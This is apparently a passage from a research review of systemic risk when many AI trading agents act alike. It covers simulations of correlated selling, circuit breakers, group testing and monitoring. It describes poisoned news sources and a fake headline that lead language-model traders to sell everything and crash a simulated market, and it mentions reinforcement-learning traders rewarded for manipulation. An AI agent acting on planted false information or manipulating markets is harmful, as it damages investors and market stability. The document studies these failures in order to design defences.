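The agents also run an automatic risk check every day. Half of them follow a volatility target, which makes them sell when recent price swings get too large. Three in ten have a loss rule, which halves their holdings after a 15 per cent loss. The agents trade on the same day, and their net orders move prices. Kohli drew the underlying returns from 33 years of US share prices, so he could separate the part of each fall that the agents caused.

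When agents managed 5 per cent of the market, they lowered the index by at least 1.4 per cent in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods. Kohli then changed the agents and measured how this figure moved:

| Change | Worst index losses caused by agents | Clients' risk-adjusted return per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| More personal advice | 6% larger | 0.4 points higher |
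| Strong random noise in agents' views | 12% larger | 2.3 points lower |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller | 0.4 points higher |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | 52% smaller | No measurable change |
| Spread trades, varied settings and a trading cap | 63% smaller | No measurable cost |

Diversifying the providers failed because agents' views mostly lead them to move money from one share to another. An agent with a negative view of a bank and a positive view of a retailer sells the bank's shares and buys the retailer's, which leaves the index roughly unchanged. The index falls when agents sell shares in general, and the risk rules make them do so at the same time.

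Diverse views can even make a fall in an index slightly worse. In Kohli's model, the price effect of an imbalance between sales and purchases grows with the square root of the imbalance. Extra sales worth 1 per cent of a day's volume therefore move a price about four times as far in a balanced market as in one where sales already exceed purchases, or purchases exceed sales, by 4 per cent. Agents with similar views create such imbalances in individual shares, so general selling lowers the prices of those shares less.

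Little of this is herding in the strict sense. Kohli also ran a harsher version in which all agents followed risk rules and prices moved in proportion to orders. Even then, the estimated feedback gain between falling prices and selling reached only 0.06, meaning the feedback made a fall about 6 per cent larger. The volatility targets responded mostly to swings that began outside the group, so the agents were mainly reacting in the same way to a shared cause.

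Which remedy works best depends on the rule the agents follow. When all agents used volatility targets, varying the settings cut the worst losses by 65 per cent and slower trading cut them by 19 per cent. When all agents used loss rules, slower trading cut the worst losses by 34 per cent, while varying the settings made no clear difference.

The simulation also provides some evidence that staggering reviews reduces losses. Kohli compared the agents with a traditional automated service that had the same views but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on a staggered schedule. The agents caused losses 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, though the estimates are noisy and the traditional service also traded less readily. Capping the agents' share of the market was less effective, because losses grow only roughly with the square root of that share. To match the combined remedy, a cap would have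 to cut the share by about seven eighths.

### When diversity does matter

The exception is a false belief that enters through one provider. Kohli made the agents on one provider too pessimistic for five days, as a poisoned news source might. When that provider served 80 per cent of clients, the index fell by an extra 1.05 per cent at the worst point. With ten equal providers, the same error at one of them lowered the index by only 0.19 per cent.

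Diverse providers gave no protection when the false information reached every provider. The extra fall was 1.22 per cent with the dominant provider and 1.28 per cent with ten equal ones. The combined remedy roughly halved the extra fall, to 0.64 per cent. Diverse providers also had no measurable effect on crowding in individual shares, although more personal advice reduced it somewhat.

Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 fall by 8.6 percentage points without the combined remedy and by 2.5 points with it. In 2008, however, the final fall was 1.5 points smaller than without agents, because they had sold early and begun to buy back before the bottom.

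The combined remedy worked under all 14 alternative sets of assumptions that Kohli tried, with reductions of 59 to 70 per cent. But his agents follow fixed rules and do not learn, so the simulation cannot show whether learning agents with varied settings would gradually become alike again. It also leaves out investors who might buy when the agents sell, or sell ahead of them. The simulation is good evidence that agents have to differ in the rule that makes them move together, but it gives only a rough idea of the size of a real crash.

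### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker interrupts a feedback loop when activity or prices cross a threshold. It is very useful because it can work even when no one knows why the agents are acting together, but it has to trigger in time.

Wang and Saxena tested this with language-model traders. They measured how three models traded a single position, then simulated a market with up to several hundred agents that made the same decisions. After one fake headline, all three models sold everything they held. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and all the orders arrived at almost the same time. The trading pause that US exchanges apply to individual large stocks did not start in any of 300 runs with a fake headline.

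Automatic order freezes and hard loss limits removed the crash. Both worked outside the language model, so they could act without waiting for its output. They also stopped 400 agents that sold as prices fell from deepening a crash the size of the one in 2010. Without these controls, the agents had deepened it from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. Yet none of the 15 academic trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that bypasses the model. Loss limits need care because a loss rule that makes many agents sell at once was one source of the trouble in Kohli's market.

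Kohli's own circuit breaker capped the agents' trading once it exceeded a set share of daily volume. The strictest version cut the worst losses by 59 per cent but was active on 54 per cent of days, which is closer to a permanent restriction than an emergency measure. The loosest version cut them by 27 per cent and was active on 10 per cent of days. When Kohli combined a moderate version with slower trading and varied risk settings, the breaker was needed on fewer than 1 per cent of days.

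A pause also leaves the agents' policies unchanged. It gives people time to expose a fake headline, but if the agents still sell when trading resumes, prices keep falling. Going back to earlier policies, as Hammond and colleagues propose, would help if a recent update caused the problem, but not if the older policies reacted the same way.

### What would a group test measure?

When a developer tests one agent alone, no other agent reacts to it. A driver that moves to the faster road passes such a test, even though too many drivers would switch if a whole city did the same. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that security tests of leading models covered only individual systems, and Google DeepMind wrote in June 2026 that most safety evaluations still examined models in isolation.

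A tester can measure how strongly one agent responds to others by varying what the others seem to be doing. The tester also needs to know how the group's combined response changes what each agent sees next, because the feedback gain depends on both.

Suppose a 1 per cent fall in an index makes a group of agents sell shares worth 2 per cent of a day's trading, and those sales push the index down by another 0.4 per cent. The gain is 0.4, so repeated rounds of selling turn the initial 1 per cent fall into a fall of 1.67 per cent. Kohli uses the agents' total trading and public prices to estimate how much the agents trade in response to price changes and how much their trades move prices. In a real market, bad news can cause both the fall and the sales, which makes the estimate unreliable. Testers can avoid this problem in a simulated market by moving the price at random and measuring the response.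 They should try large movements as well as small ones, since some groups recover only from small disturbances.

Measuring sensitivity to early moves requires many copies of the same group. The tester changes the first few choices in some copies and leaves the others unchanged, then compares how widely the final outcomes differ. The unchanged copies show how much variation comes from chance. In the song experiment, this test would have identified the groups that followed their first 30 agents.

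To measure recovery, the tester applies a shock, removes it, and records how far the group strays, how long it takes to return, and whether it swings past its starting point. This requires removing the shock, which the experiment on large networks of coding agents did not do.

These tests also need realistic delays, group sizes and mixtures of models. Rival developers would have to test their agents together, and Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder this. They suggest that governments could help organise joint tests.

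A supervisor may be able to monitor a live system using only totals. Kohli built a warning index from the agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of orders on prices. He calculated it from the first half of each of 240 simulated economies. In the 80 he held back for testing, it explained 56 per cent of the variation in the worst losses in the second half, while the concentration of model providers explained none. The estimated gain added nothing to the forecast, presumably because the gain was so small in these economies. Platforms could add random noise to the totals to protect clients. With ten million clients, a circuit breaker that used the noisy totals worked as well as one that used exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, false alarms triggered the breaker on an extra 23 per cent of days.

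### What should come first?

Nagaraj and Lee prioritize limits on shared models over monitoring, which they argue cannot remove the risk of a system-wide failure. Their proof concerns irreversible harm and assumes that no check can intercept the harmful action once an agent is running. The conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. Kohli objects that diversifying providers did not reduce market-wide selling in his simulation. Both can be right, since a sell-off builds up through many trades that a circuit breaker can interrupt, whereas a compromised provider may do its damage in one step. Kohli's misinformation experiment supports Nagaraj and Lee on compromised providers.

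Another dispute is whether the same limits should apply to every agent. Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, trained three kinds of reinforcement-learning trader with different rewards and used hourly cryptocurrency data for a pilot. Herd-followers had the most frequent but shortest periods of stress, while manipulators had the fewest but longest. Zheng therefore prefers rules for particular behaviours to uniform limits on volatility or turnover. Such rules would be hard to enforce, because a regulator can see an agent's trades but usually not the reward that shaped them. Uniform limits are cruder, but regulators can apply them without knowing the reward.

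People also disagree about how soon any of this will be needed. In November 2026, St. Clair reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for a while. But Wang and Saxena note that the brokerage Robinhood had already reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September. Professional trading desks may well be slow to hand control to agents, but small investors could reach the scale of these simulations first.
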